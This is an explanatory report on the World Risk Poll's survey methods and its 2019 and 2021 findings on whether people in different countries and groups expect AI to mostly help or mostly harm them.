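# The World Risk Poll and What It Shows About Global Views of AI

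## Who runs the World Risk Poll and how it surveys the world

The World Risk Poll is an international survey of how people perceive risks to their safety and how often those risks have harmed them. The British charity Lloyd's Register Foundation funds it, and the American polling company Gallup conducts it every two years as part of the Gallup World Poll, its regular survey of people aged 15 and over in more than 140 countries. The subjects have ranged from severe weather to violence at work. In 2019 and 2021, interviewers also asked whether artificial intelligence would mostly help or mostly harm people in the respondent's country over the next 20 years. This question is useful for studying opinion about AI because Gallup asked it in Mali, Nepal and Honduras as well as in Germany and the United States. The reliability of the results depends on how Gallup found respondents and how it turned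 their answers into national and global percentages.

### The Foundation and its reasons for a poll

Lloyd's Register and the Lloyd's of London insurance market are separate organisations that share only the origin of their names, as Lloyd's Register Foundation explains to users of its archive. Lloyd's Register began in 1760, when eleven men met in Edward Lloyd's London coffee house to plan a published list grading the quality of ships. Their society grew into a business that inspects and certifies ships. In 2012, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Our history*, Lloyd's Register became a company limited by shares, with the new Foundation as its sole shareholder. The Foundation is a charity funded by its investments and by the company. It awarded 96 grants worth £18.6 million in 2025/26, according to its *About us*.

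Richard Clegg, then the Foundation's chief executive, and Andrew Rzepa, then a partner at Gallup, made the case for the poll at its launch in *Talking Risk Across the World*. They argued that misjudging a danger can be fatal, and that data on how people judge danger were scarcest in low- and middle-income countries, which account for more than 90% of the world's deaths from unintentional injury. They also wanted to hear from every part of the world about the newer worries of climate change and AI. The plan was to interview people every two years for eight years and make the data free to all.

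Gallup's researchers worked on the questionnaire from September 2018 to February 2019, as they describe in Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Talking Risk* (2019). They read the existing research on risk perception and interviewed 23 experts, including the economist Angus Deaton and the statistician David Spiegelhalter. They then tested a draft on 90 people in eight countries through "cognitive interviews". These lasted 40 to 60 minutes and covered how people understood each question as well as how they answered it. Another 90 people took part in a pilot survey.

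Some of the draft questions failed in testing. People struggled to rate the likelihood of an event from 0 to 100, so Gallup switched to simpler scales. In several languages the word for "risk" had more than one meaning, so interviewers now read out a definition. The pilot took 18 minutes on average against a target of ten, so many questions were cut. Some respondents with less education found the concepts of AI, genetically modified food and self-driving vehicles hard to understand. Most of the test countries had only ten interviews, too few to show how common such confusion was.

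### Four waves

| Wave (year of interviews) | Interviews | Countries and territories | First reports | Interview mode in China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 154,195 | 142 | 2020 | Face to face |
| 2021 | 125,911 | 121 | 2022 | Mobile telephone |
| 2023 | 146,910 | 142 | 2024 | Opt-in web panel |
| 2025 | 143,459 | 140 | 2026 | Opt-in web panel |

The interview totals come from Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll 2026 Methodology* (2026). The Foundation labels its recent reports by year of publication, so "World Risk Poll 2024" means interviews from 2023 and "World Risk Poll 2026" means interviews from 2025. The year of the interviews is the safer label when citing the poll, though fieldwork in a few countries runs into the following year. In Bangladesh, interviewers for the 2021 wave started in late February 2022 and finished in March, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

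### From a front door to a global percentage

Gallup aims for a probability sample in each country it surveys, except in China since 2023. In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known chance of being selected. Gallup interviews people in person in most of the world and by telephone in North America, Western Europe, the richer parts of Asia and the Gulf states.

For in-person interviews, Gallup divides each country by region or settlement size and draws 100 to 125 small areas, with probability proportional to population where census figures allow. Interviewers complete eight or ten interviews in each area, for a total of about 1,000 per country. Selecting areas this way gives people in large and small areas the same chance of being interviewed, because a district with ten times as many people is ten times as likely to be chosen, but each of its residents is then a tenth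 as likely to be interviewed.

Within the area, the interviewer has little choice over whom to interview. A supervisor fixes the starting address. With his or her back to the entrance, the interviewer goes right and tries the third household, returning up to twice if nobody is available. The interviewer lists everyone aged 15 or over who lives there, and a computer picks one of them at random. If that person refuses, the interviewer must go on to another household rather than accept a willing relative. This keeps talkative family members from selecting themselves, but the sample can still lean towards households where people are at home and willing to talk.

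For telephone interviews, Gallup generates numbers at random or draws them from a representative list, usually mixing landlines and mobiles. Because a household shares a landline, the interviewer asks for the member whose birthday comes next or picks one at random from a list of members. Whoever answers a mobile is normally the respondent, since it usually belongs to one person. Interviewers make at least five attempts, on different days and at different hours.

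The World Risk Poll aims to ask everyone in a country the same questions. For the 2021 wave, Gallup wrote master questionnaires in English, French, Spanish, Portuguese, Russian and Arabic, and local partners translated these into more than 100 languages (Lloyd's Register Foundation, 2022). Either two people translated independently and a third settled the differences, or a second translator with survey experience revised the first one's work. Interviewers had to keep to the script, and supervisors checked at least 30% of in-person interviews and 15% of telephone interviews.

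Gallup next weights the interviews within each country. It first corrects for household size. Once the interviewer is at the door, someone who lives with three other adults is a quarter as likely to be selected as someone who lives alone, and so counts for four times as much. Gallup then adjusts the sample to match the population by gender and age and, where the figures are reliable, by education or social status. Finally, it rescales the weights so that they add up to the number of interviews. The series has a small break because the first step corrected only for household size in 2019. For the 2021 wave, Gallup added a correction, in every country surveyed face to face, for the unequal chances of selecting areas and households.

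To calculate global figures, Gallup applies a projection weight, which makes each country count in proportion to its population aged 15 and over. The national weights alone would count India and Iceland by the number of people Gallup interviewed in each. Suppose the world had two countries, A with 900 million people of that age and B with 100 million, and Gallup interviewed 1,000 people in each. If 60% of people in A and 20% in B think a technology will mostly help, the plain average of the two countries is 40%. With projection weights, each respondent in A stands for 900,000 people and each respondent in B for 100,000, so the global figure is 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 20 = 56%. A ten-point fall in A would then lower the global figure by nine points, while the same fall in B would lower it by one.

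The poll's global percentages describe the world's people, not an average of its countries, so a few very large countries account for much of each figure. China carried the most weight in 2021, and any change in how Gallup interviews people there can shift the global figure even if nobody has changed their mind.

### How much of a difference is noise

Even a perfect sample misses the true figure by some amount. The standard margin of error at 95% confidence is 1.96 × √(P(1 − P)/n), where P is the share giving a particular answer and n is the number of interviews. The margin is widest when P is one half, which for 1,000 interviews gives 1.96 × √(0.25/1,000), or 3.1 percentage points.

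That holds for a simple random sample, which the poll's samples are not. Weighting makes some respondents count for more than others, which reduces the information a sample of a given size provides. The design effect is the factor by which weighting and clustering raise the variance of an estimate above that of a simple random sample, and the margin of error grows by its square root. With a design effect of 1.5, which is typical of the poll, the margin is 3.1 × √1.5, or about 3.8 points. The United Kingdom and the United States both had margins of 3.8 points in 2021. Italy had a design effect of 2.70 and a margin of 5.1 points, so its 1,000 interviews gave about as much information as 370 from a simple random sample.

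The margins of error in the country tables account for weighting but not for clustering, so they are too small for countries where Gallup interviews in person. Neighbours tend to resemble one another, so ten interviews in one village provide less information than ten scattered across the country. The extra design effect from clustering is 1 + (c − 1) × ρ, where c is the number of interviews in each area and ρ measures how alike people in the same area are on the question. In the methodology for the first wave, Lloyd's Register Foundation (2019) gives an example with ten interviews per area and a ρ of 0.1, which produces an effect of 1.9. Combined with the weighting effect of 1.5, this raises the margin from 3.8 to about 5.2 points, though the true ρ differs from question to question.

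A comparison of two waves combines the uncertainty of both. If each has a margin of 3.8 points, the margin on the change is √(3.8² + 3.8²), or about 5.4 points, so a national figure that moves from 40% to 44% between 2019 and 2021 may reflect no real change. With the clustering in the example above, the margin on the change is about 7.4 points. The two waves have 119 countries in common, so a reader who checks each one should expect about six to show a statistically significant change at the 95% level by chance alone.

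Writers on the AI question often use net help, the percentage answering "mostly help" minus the percentage answering "mostly harm". Net help has a larger margin of error than either percentage alone. If 40% say help and 30% say harm, and the design effect is 1.5, the net figure is +10 with a margin of about 6.3 points. A change between two such waves has to exceed about 8.9 points to be statistically significant.

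### Where the design is weak

These margins of error do not account for people who never respond. Gallup does not publish response rates by country for this poll, but the Foundation's method documents give the median rate for each region.

| Region | 2019 | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern/Western Europe | 7% | 4% | 3% |
| Northern America | 6% | 6% | 12% |
| Eastern Asia | 14% | 5.5% | 4% (without China) |
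| Eastern Europe | 47% | 7% | 51% |
| Southeastern Asia | 48% | 15% | 34% |
| Southern Asia | 64% | 68% | 65% |
| Central/Western Africa | 80% | 69% | 70% |

In the median country of northern and western Europe, about 24 of every 25 people whom Gallup tried to interview in 2021 did not take part. A low response rate biases a result only when the people who answer differ from those who refuse on what the survey measures. Weighting by age, gender and education corrects only for differences in those traits. If people who agree to talk to a stranger about risk were also more curious about technology, for example, the weighting would miss it. The problem is worst in rich countries, where Gallup relies on the telephone, so comparisons between Europe and Africa are between a sample with a very high refusal rate and one with a low rate.

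Gallup also leaves out places that interviewers cannot safely or practically reach. In 2021, these exclusions covered 23% of the population in Mali, 20% in Cameroon and 14% in Laos. The 2019 sample for China left out Xinjiang and Tibet, about 5% of the population, while the 2021 sample left out only Tibet. In Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, migrants can take part only if they speak Arabic, English, Hindi or Urdu. In every country, Gallup excludes barracks, dormitories and other institutions. Mali's national results therefore cover only the safer and more accessible part of the country, and views of a new technology may well differ in the rest.

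The pandemic did more harm to the comparison that matters most here, between the two waves that asked about AI. The 2021 wave covered 21 fewer countries than the 2019 wave, with the largest drop in sub-Saharan Africa, from 34 countries to 22. Lloyd's Register Foundation publishes trends only for countries present in both waves, which is the right remedy for missing countries, but it has no such remedy for the change in interview method. In 36 of the 119 shared countries, including China, Russia, Brazil and Mexico, Gallup interviewed people in person in 2019 and by telephone in 2021. The two methods differ greatly, as Eastern Europe's response rate shows. It fell from 47% to 7%, then recovered once Gallup returned to people's homes in much of the region. Telephone samples also exclude people without a telephone. The Foundation makes the modest and fair claim that careful sampling and weighting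 "generally help address" the problem, but nobody can fully separate a change of opinion from a change of method in those 36 countries.

Gallup changed its method in China again in 2023, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll 2024 Report Methodology* (2024), moving to an online questionnaire for members of commercial opt-in panels. People sign up for these panels themselves, so their chance of selection is unknown. Gallup set quotas for age, gender, region and education. It then compared the panel members with respondents from its 2020 and 2021 telephone surveys in China, estimated how likely each kind of person was to come from the panel, and used those estimates to weight the responses. The weighting can correct only for characteristics that both surveys recorded, and the panels exclude people who never go online. Gallup used the same approach in 2025, with 3,010 interviews.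 That year's country table gives a margin of 2.4 points for China, but Lloyd's Register Foundation warns that intervals from such a sample are not conventional margins of sampling error.

The two existing sets of AI answers predate this switch, but the problem would affect any future wave that asked the question again. The share of people with no opinion would be affected most, because Gallup's quality checks for the web survey remove respondents who choose "don't know" too often. This is a sensible way to exclude people who click through without reading, but it may also exclude people who really have no view.

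### The Foundation's work on AI and robotics

The Foundation's other work gives it an interest in whether the public worries about AI. It published a foresight review of robotics and autonomous systems, and it has supported the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. At the University of York, it has backed the Assuring Autonomy International Programme and the Centre for Assuring Autonomy, which both work on how to show that an autonomous system is safe enough to use. But Gallup chose the respondents, and the Foundation publishes the full list of questions and the individual answers, so anyone can check the poll for bias.

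## What the AI question asked, and why the series stops in 2021

In the 2021 wave, interviewers first described AI as machines or robots able to "think and make decisions on their own". They then asked whether AI would help or harm people in the respondent's country over the next 20 years, and told respondents to say so if they had no opinion. The 2019 wording was similar but not identical. No other question in the poll deals with AI in general, so its well-known AI figures all depend on how people understood this description and question.

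### What each part of the question can show

Describing AI as thinking machines lets people answer even if they have never heard the term. The description also brings robots to mind, and a respondent who pictures a humanoid robot may not count the software that ranks posts on her phone as AI. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll 2021* (2022) cautions that people's understanding of AI may vary widely.

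If a respondent asked what the phrase meant, the interviewer had to reply, "Please think about how you understand this issue", and repeat that it was fine to have no opinion. In 2019 alone, this rule kept more than 5,000 interviewers from making up their own definitions. But it also means nobody can tell from the data whether two people who gave the same answer were thinking of the same technology.

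The choice between "mostly help" and "mostly harm" is simple to translate and compare, but it doesn't show what kind of harm people expect. A taxi driver who expects to lose his job and a person who expects AI to wipe out humanity both count as "mostly harm". "Mostly" is also ambiguous, since it could refer to how likely the harm is, how large it is or how many people it affects. Suppose a respondent thinks AI will very probably make her country richer but has a one-in-ten chance of causing a catastrophe. She could reasonably answer "mostly help" because that outcome is likelier, or "mostly harm" because the catastrophe would matter more.

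The answers also do not measure how strongly people feel. On climate change, the same questionnaires offered three levels, from "very serious threat" to "not a threat at all". On AI, mild unease and dread count as the same answer, so the poll cannot show whether people worry more about AI or about climate change.

The question had no good answer for someone who expected AI to both help and harm people a great deal. Interviewers could record "neither" if a respondent volunteered it, but that answer also fits someone who thinks AI will hardly matter. Only 2% of people worldwide gave it in 2021. The 2019 questionnaire let interviewers record "both" for its opening question, which asked whether the word "risk" suggests opportunity or danger, but not for the question on AI.

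The poll asked about AI's effect on "this country". The answers are useful to a government deciding how to regulate, but they don't measure what people expect for themselves or for the rest of the world. A Kenyan who thinks AI will enrich America and destroy jobs in Nairobi should answer "mostly harm", even if he believes humanity as a whole will gain. The poll's global figure is therefore the share of people who expect AI to help their own country. Writers misreport it if they present it as the share who think AI will be good for the world.

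The 20-year horizon, which runs to 2039 for the first wave and 2041 for the second, directs attention beyond the products available at the time. But a respondent who expects ten bad years of unemployment followed by ten good ones has to combine them into a single answer, and that answer does not show how fast she thinks the technology will develop.

Inviting people to say they have no opinion is probably the best feature of the question, because many people will invent a view if an interviewer seems to expect one. In 2021, the no-opinion share was 30% worldwide, including 22% who said they had no opinion and 8% who did not know or refused to answer. This share does not separate people who have never heard of AI from people who have thought about it and cannot decide.

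Ignoring people without an opinion can make a group seem more fearful than it is, as the 2019 results by age show. Lloyd's Register Foundation (2019) found that 42% of women aged 15 to 29 expected AI to mostly help, against 28% of women aged 65 and over. The share expecting harm was 31% in both groups, but 41% of the older women had no opinion, against 27% of the younger women.

### What changed between the two questionnaires

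Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll Questions* (2025) lists the questions for all four waves and, under most repeated questions, gives the other years interviewers asked them. The AI question has no such note in the 2021 list, although the 2019 list marks it as repeated. The questionnaires show that Gallup kept the substance of the question but changed its wording and setting.

| | 2019 | 2021 |
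|---|---|---|
| Position | Third in a list, after genetically modified food and nuclear power | On its own, after a question about self-driving cars |
| Description of AI | Machines or robots that can think and make decisions | The same, with "on their own" added |
| Invitation to have no opinion | Once, before the list | Directly after the question about AI |
| Possible answers | Mostly help, mostly harm, no opinion, neither, don't know, refused | The same |

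Each change could have affected the answers. "On their own" makes the machines sound more independent, which some people may find threatening. In 2019, respondents had just given their view of genetically modified food, which 48% of people worldwide expected to mostly harm and 21% to mostly help. In 2021, they had just said whether they would feel safe in a car with no driver, and 65% said they would not. Neither question was a neutral lead-in, and we can't tell from the published results which one made people more wary of AI. To find out, Gallup would have had to give the two versions to random halves of the same sample.

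### The 2019 results and the Oxford analysis

Worldwide, 41% of people in 2019 expected AI to mostly help, 30% expected it to mostly harm, and 29% did not choose either. Opinion on AI had little to do with national income, with 44% of people in high-income countries and 45% in low-income countries expecting it to help. Opinion on genetically modified food, by contrast, was much more favourable in poor countries. Lloyd's Register Foundation also found that more people expected harm from AI in countries where trust in scientists was lower. Because this finding compares countries, it does not show that the individuals who distrust scientists are the ones who expect AI to do harm.

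Neudert, Knuutila and Howard (2020), in *Global Attitudes Towards AI, Machine Learning & Automated Decision Making*, analysed the same answers for the Oxford Commission on AI and Good Governance, a University of Oxford project on the use of AI in government. They found that the share expecting harm was 49% in Latin America and the Caribbean, 47% in North America and 43% in Europe, but 25% in Southeast Asia and 11% in East Asia. In China it was 9%.

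Executives and officials were the most optimistic occupational group, with 47% expecting AI to mostly help and 36% expecting it to mostly harm. Among construction and manufacturing workers, 35% expected help and 42% expected harm. This fits the idea that people fear AI when it threatens their work, but the results for farmers and other agricultural workers are harder to explain this way. Only 38% of them expected AI to help, yet just 28% expected harm, and a third chose neither. Among those who chose one or the other, 58% said "help", about the same as the 57% among executives and officials. These comparisons do not separate the effect of a person's job from that of their country. Many of the world's farmers live in Asia and Africa, where expectations of harm were lower than in the Americas regardless of occupation.

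Two details of the Oxford report can mislead. Its tables have columns for "neither" and "do not know" but none for "no opinion", which interviewers explicitly offered as an answer. The "neither" column, which reaches 21% in Southeast Asia, almost certainly consists mainly of people with no opinion. In their conclusions, Neudert and colleagues also describe people in South and East Asia as much more likely to see AI as beneficial. This is true of East Asia, but in their table 31% of respondents in South Asia chose help and 33% chose harm.

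They infer from the level of concern that public agencies in many countries will struggle to convince voters that machine learning is worth the investment. That may be true, but it goes further than the question allows. Interviewers did not mention public agencies, and a person who fears thinking robots might still be happy for software to process her tax return.

### A steady world and a large shift in the Americas

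Among the countries in both waves, the share of people expecting AI to mostly help was 40% in 2019 and 39% in 2021, while the share expecting harm went from 30% to 28%. World opinion appears not to have changed overall, but the share expecting harm fell to 34% in Northern America and in Latin America and the Caribbean.

| | Mostly help, 2019 → 2021 | Mostly harm, 2019 → 2021 | Chose neither side, 2019 → 2021 |
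|---|---|---|---|
| Countries in both waves | 40% → 39% | 30% → 28% | 30% → 33% |
| Northern America | 41% → 33% | 47% → 34% | 12% → 33% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 26% → 30% | 49% → 34% | 25% → 36% |

The last column is 100% minus the two main answers. Falls of 13 and 15 points are too large to be sampling error. The Oxford calculations did not cause them either, since Lloyd's Register Foundation published the same 47% and 49% for 2019. Nor were the 2019 percentages inflated by leaving out people with no opinion, because the Oxford figures for each region add up to 100% with those people included.

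A change in the countries surveyed cannot explain the gap. Northern America consisted of the United States and Canada in both years. In Latin America and the Caribbean, Gallup surveyed 19 countries in 2019 and 18 in 2021. Even if opinion had stayed the same everywhere and everyone in the part of the region missing in 2021 had said "mostly harm", that part would need to contain about 23% of the region's adults to account for the fall from 49% to 34%. Only Brazil and Mexico are anywhere near that large, and Gallup surveyed both countries each time.

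The interview method is a more serious possibility in Latin America. According to Lloyd's Register Foundation, Gallup interviewed everyone there in person in 2019. It then switched to the telephone in Brazil, Mexico and other countries. This left out people without a telephone, who are probably also less often online, and people without internet access were less optimistic about AI in 2021. The switch could therefore have made the region look less worried than it was. Wellcome, a British charity that funds health research, warned that a similar switch in 82 countries may have affected the answers to its own Gallup survey. In Northern America, though, Gallup used the telephone in both waves.

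The remaining possible explanations are the wording and a real change of mind in Northern America. "Mostly help" and "mostly harm" both fell there, while the share choosing neither side almost tripled. Among people who did take a side, the share saying "harm" barely changed, from 53% in 2019 to 51% in 2021. It seems much more likely that people declined to give an opinion than that they lost their fear. The new questionnaire could have encouraged this, because people heard the invitation to have no opinion immediately after the question about AI instead of before a list of three technologies.

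This explanation doesn't fit Eastern Asia, where the share choosing neither side was 30% in both waves even though the wording changed everywhere. Perhaps interviewers in Northern America also became readier to accept "no opinion" as an answer. This is a guess, but the Oxford table shows that 0% of North Americans answered "do not know" in 2019, the lowest figure for any region, which may mean that interviewers there handled hesitant respondents in an unusual way.

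The fall in Latin America probably had a different mix of causes. Among people there who took a side, the share saying "harm" fell from 65% to 53%, and more people expected AI to help. Some of this shift may be real, but the poll changed its interview method and its questionnaire in the region at the same time, and the published figures are not enough to separate the effects. Neither fall is reliable evidence that people in the Americas became less afraid of AI.

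Views also changed in some regions even though the world figure stayed steady. The share expecting harm fell from 51% to 35% in Southern Europe. In Africa it rose from 31% across the continent in 2019 to between 33% and 51% in its four regions in 2021, though Gallup surveyed far fewer African countries the second time. These changes partly offset each other, and the share barely changed in Eastern Asia, which has a very large population.

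### No AI question in 2023 or 2025

The help-or-harm question does not appear in the published lists for 2023 and 2025. However, a note in the 2019 list marks the AI question as repeated in both 2021 and 2023. The note is probably a mistake, since the 2021 list also marks a question about internet use as repeated in 2023, and that question is missing from the 2023 list too. Readers can check by looking for an AI variable in the individual answers that the Foundation releases.

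Lloyd's Register Foundation's account of how it prepared the 2025 questionnaire mentions AI as a subject of earlier waves but gives no reason for leaving it out. The foundation wanted to learn more about subjects already in the poll, and its priorities were beliefs about climate change, harm from extreme weather and warnings before disasters. The module had to fit into ten minutes, and a proposed set of questions on transport was also left out.

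Lloyd's Register Foundation may have dropped the AI question after 2021 because the answers had changed so little. When choosing which 2019 questions to keep for the 2021 wave, it considered how likely the answers were to change within two years. The world figures for the AI question moved by one or two points, which would have made it a good candidate to drop if the foundation applied the same test again. This is speculation, but if it is right, the timing was unlucky, because ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, before the 2023 wave began.

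The poll therefore has only two data points on AI, both from before ChatGPT's release. Two points cannot establish a trend even when the questions are identical, and these came from different questionnaires and, in 36 countries, different interview methods. They are best treated as a record of what people expected before most of them could talk to an AI system.

### Why the question on daily risk is no substitute

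All four waves include one question that could pick up fear of AI. Interviewers ask people to name, in their own words, the greatest source of risk to their safety in daily life, and then assign the answer to a category. One category is "Internet/technology related risks".

This category is too broad to measure opinion on AI, because it also includes online fraud, bullying and any other danger that people associate with technology. The question leaves out the benefits of AI, and it concerns the respondent's own safety today, not the country's next 20 years. Most importantly, it records only the greatest risk, so a person who is very worried about AI could still name road accidents. According to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *First 2021 World Risk Poll report launched*, 13% of people named road collisions in 2021 and 12% named crime and violence. Only 7% named Covid-19, even in the middle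 of the pandemic, so a low figure for technology would be a poor guide to how many people fear AI.

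## How views of AI differ between countries and groups

In 2021, 39% of people worldwide expected AI to mostly help people in their country and 28% expected it to mostly harm them, while 30% had no opinion or did not know. These figures come from *A Digital World*, Lloyd's Register Foundation's report on that year's poll questions about AI and personal data. Views differed widely between regions.

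| Region, 2021 | Mostly help | Mostly harm | Expecting help, among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern Asia | 57% | 13% | 81% |
| Northern/Western Europe | 48% | 27% | 64% |
| Southern Europe | 44% | 35% | 56% |
| Australia and New Zealand | 43% | 26% | 62% |
| Eastern Europe | 38% | 27% | 58% |
| Southeastern Asia | 33% | 27% | 55% |
| Central Asia | 33% | 28% | 54% |
| Northern America | 33% | 34% | 49% |
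| Middle East | 32% | 32% | 50% |
| Southern Asia | 31% | 36% | 46% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 30% | 34% | 47% |
| Central/Western Africa | 30% | 37% | 45% |
| Southern Africa | 24% | 37% | 39% |
| Northern Africa | 23% | 33% | 41% |
| Eastern Africa | 22% | 51% | 30% |

People in poorer regions were more wary on the whole, but Lloyd's Register Foundation's publicity overstates the pattern. *The world is split on its trust in artificial intelligence* reported "clear majorities" expecting harm in Southern Asia and across Africa. Only Eastern Africa had a majority, and it was a bare one. *People and countries with lower incomes most wary of potential harms* listed Northern Africa among the four most worried regions, although the share expecting harm there, 33%, was lower than in Northern America or Southern Europe.

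The same page puts the share expecting harm at 35% in low-income countries and 34% in lower-middle-income ones, compared with 28% worldwide. This link with income may not last. According to the Oxford Internet Institute, opinion had little to do with national income in 2019, when North and Latin Americans were the most sceptical. The two waves also did not cover the same poor countries.

### The world without China

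Gallup could not ask people in China, Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates about discrimination, so Lloyd's Register Foundation left out all three countries when it compared people who had faced discrimination with those who had not. Their exclusion also shows how much China affects the global figure.

The 11-point global lead for "mostly help" in 2021 came almost entirely from China, where 56% expected AI to help and 13% expected harm. The rest of the world, taken together, was almost evenly divided, which the global figure obscures. In the 118 countries other than China, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, 35% of people who had faced discrimination expected help and 35% expected harm, compared with 33% and 32% of everyone else. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are too small to change the global figure much.

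### Are people in leading AI countries more hopeful?

South Korea had the largest margin of help over harm of any country, with 70% expecting AI to mostly help and 15% expecting it to mostly harm. The split was 62% to 13% in Japan and 67% to 19% in Finland. At the other end, no more than 25% of Tanzanians expected help and 62% expected harm, while in Kenya 19% expected help and 57% expected harm. Americans were almost evenly split, with 32% expecting help and 34% expecting harm, a difference well within sampling error.

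Lloyd's Register Foundation attributes the optimism in the highest-ranked countries to their leadership in AI. It argues that countries that develop a technology get much of the growth it brings, while late adopters are only customers and mostly notice the disruption. This is plausible, especially as the question asked about "this country", but there is little evidence for it. The ten countries with the highest net help were South Korea, Japan, Finland, Sweden, China, Germany, Norway, Estonia, Denmark and Iceland. Some of these are big developers of AI, but Iceland is not, and nearly all are rich countries that resemble one another in many other ways.

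The argument also depends on finding AI leaders among the optimistic countries, and there will usually be a few. A fairer test would start with the leaders. The Foundation notes that the United States and China had the most private investment in AI between 2013 and 2021. Net help was +43 in China and −2 in the United States. Two countries can't settle the matter, but the US result is a serious problem for the theory because the country has the world's best-known AI companies. Later polling doesn't support the theory either. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* reports that people in advanced economies were generally the most pessimistic.

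### Men and women, online and offline

| Group, 2021 | Mostly help | Mostly harm | Expecting help, among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 42% | 27% | 61% |
| Women | 35% | 29% | 55% |
| Has internet access | 44% | 26% | 63% |
| No internet access | 28% | 32% | 47% |
| Religion important in daily life | 32% | 34% | 48% |
| Religion not important | 48% | 21% | 70% |
| Has faced discrimination (without China) | 35% | 35% | 50% |
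| Has not faced discrimination (without China) | 33% | 32% | 51% |

The gap between men and women is modest worldwide but wider in countries as different as Sweden and Kenya. In Sweden, 65% of men and 50% of women expected AI to help, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation. In Kenya, the figures were 25% and 13%, according to the Foundation's summary for that country. Women worldwide were less likely than men to have used the internet in the past month (59% against 66%), which might explain some of the global gap. Internet use can hardly explain the gap in Sweden, where 92% of even the poorest fifth were online.

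Internet access made a bigger difference. Of people with access, 44% expected AI to mostly help, compared with 28% of people without access, a gap of 16 points. Part of the gap exists because people without access were less likely to take a side (60% did, compared with 70% of people with access). Among those who took a side, 63% (44/70) of people with access expected help, compared with 47% (28/60) of people without. If people without access had taken sides as often as people with access but kept their own split, 33% (0.70 × 47%) of them would have expected help, and the gap would have been 11 points. A little under a third of the gap therefore comes from how often people took a side, and the rest comes from what they expected.

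People offline were more likely than people online to say they did not know or to refuse to answer (15% compared with 5%). About the same share of each group said they had no opinion (23% offline, 22% online).

Lloyd's Register Foundation suggests that people who use digital assistants and other everyday AI grow comfortable with the technology. People online are more likely than people offline to expect AI to help. They also have more schooling, but that is not the main reason for the difference. The Foundation checked this by looking at people with at most eight years of education. In this group, 34% expected AI to help, compared with 43% of those with internet access. Since 38% of the group had been online in the past month, the figure for the offline majority works out at about 28%, if recent use is a fair stand-in for access. The gap of about 15 points is almost as large as the gap between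 everyone online and everyone offline.

Country might explain some of any difference in views of AI between people with little schooling who have been online and people who are offline. In Eastern Africa only 12% of people with little schooling had been online, and in Southern Asia 17%. In Eastern Asia more than half of all adults had this little schooling, and most of the region was online. The online group therefore probably includes a great many people in China and very few in Uganda. Comparing it with people offline is partly a comparison between Eastern Asia and the poorest regions, and the published figures do not hold country constant.

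Kenya's results don't fit the idea that familiarity through the internet makes people more confident about AI. About 48% of Kenyans had been online in the past month (averaging the country's five income groups), against 29% across Eastern Africa, yet 57% of Kenyans expected harm from AI, compared with 51% in the region. In Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Eastern Africa is not ready to accept artificial intelligence*, Sarah Cumbers, then the charity's director of evidence and insight, also suggested that people there might fear losing their jobs to automation. People who go online could fear that as much as those who don't, or more.

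The true gap between people online and offline may be larger than the published one. Only internet users were asked three questions about the theft and misuse of their data shortly before the question on AI. This could have made them gloomier about technology, though nobody can tell how large any effect was.

When the results came out, Cumbers described "a correlation between exposure and trust". "Correlation" is the right word, although the press release containing the quotation calls exposure "a key factor". Newer survey results are mixed. Across 25 countries, Pew Research Center (2025) found that people who use the internet less often were more likely to be worried about AI. But Pew Research Center's *Younger adults are more wary of AI's potential impact on society* (2026) shows more wariness among younger Americans, who presumably have plenty of exposure.

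### Religion and the American exception

The largest group difference Lloyd's Register Foundation reports is between religious and less religious people. Among people who expected AI to either help or harm, 48% of those who called religion important in their daily lives expected it to help, compared with 70% of the rest. Some of this gap again reflects differences between countries, since only 17% of people in Eastern Asia, the most optimistic region, called religion important.

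The gap between religious and non-religious people is more persistent than the gap between people with and without internet access. Among people with both internet access and post-secondary education, 47% of the religious and 64% of the non-religious expected AI to help. The religious gap also appears within the United States, where 25% of people who called religion important expected AI to help, compared with 43% of other Americans.

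The Foundation uses religion to explain why Americans were so much less hopeful about AI than Europeans despite their country's lead in the technology. Religion was important to 58% of Americans but to 31% of people in Northern and Western Europe. Only 25% of religious Americans expected AI to help, compared with 43% of non-religious Americans, which was still below the 48% average in Northern and Western Europe. If only 31% of Americans were religious and each group kept its views, 37% of Americans (0.31 × 25 + 0.69 × 43) would expect AI to help. That is five points above the actual figure of 32% but 11 points below the European figure, so religion can account for about a third of the difference at most.

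The Foundation also suggests that AI makes many people uneasy "from a theological perspective". The poll doesn't test this. Gallup asks a yes-or-no question about whether religion is important in a person's daily life, and *Exposure to automation explains religious declines*, a study that uses the same question, acknowledges that it does not assess specific beliefs. The study's title also suggests another explanation. If living and working with machines makes people less religious, it might also make them more relaxed about AI, and the two attitudes would then go together even if theology played no part. Age and politics could also be involved, but the published comparisons leave both out.

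Surveys would need more detailed questions to show whether religious people object to the idea of a thinking machine or just worry more about work. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), a survey of American attitudes to AI, asked people to rate eight concerns from 1 to 7 and to judge AI's likely effect on jobs, healthcare, public safety, education and quality of life. A survey could combine questions like these with questions about belief.

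No published study appears to have tested the Foundation's explanations on the 2021 individual answers. Neudert and colleagues' 2020 analysis for the Oxford Commission on AI and Good Governance used the 2019 answers. A researcher could run the test without much difficulty by comparing each respondent only with others in the same country and adjusting for age, sex, education, income, religion and internet access at the same time. Until someone does, the group differences reliably describe how views vary but are only weak evidence of why.

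### People who have faced discrimination

Worldwide, people who had faced discrimination because of their skin colour, ethnic group or sex were slightly more likely than others to expect help from AI, and also slightly more likely to expect harm. The main difference was that fewer of them had no opinion (27%, compared with 32% of others). These figures exclude China, which lowers the share expecting help in both groups, so neither group's share is comparable with the 39% who expect help worldwide.

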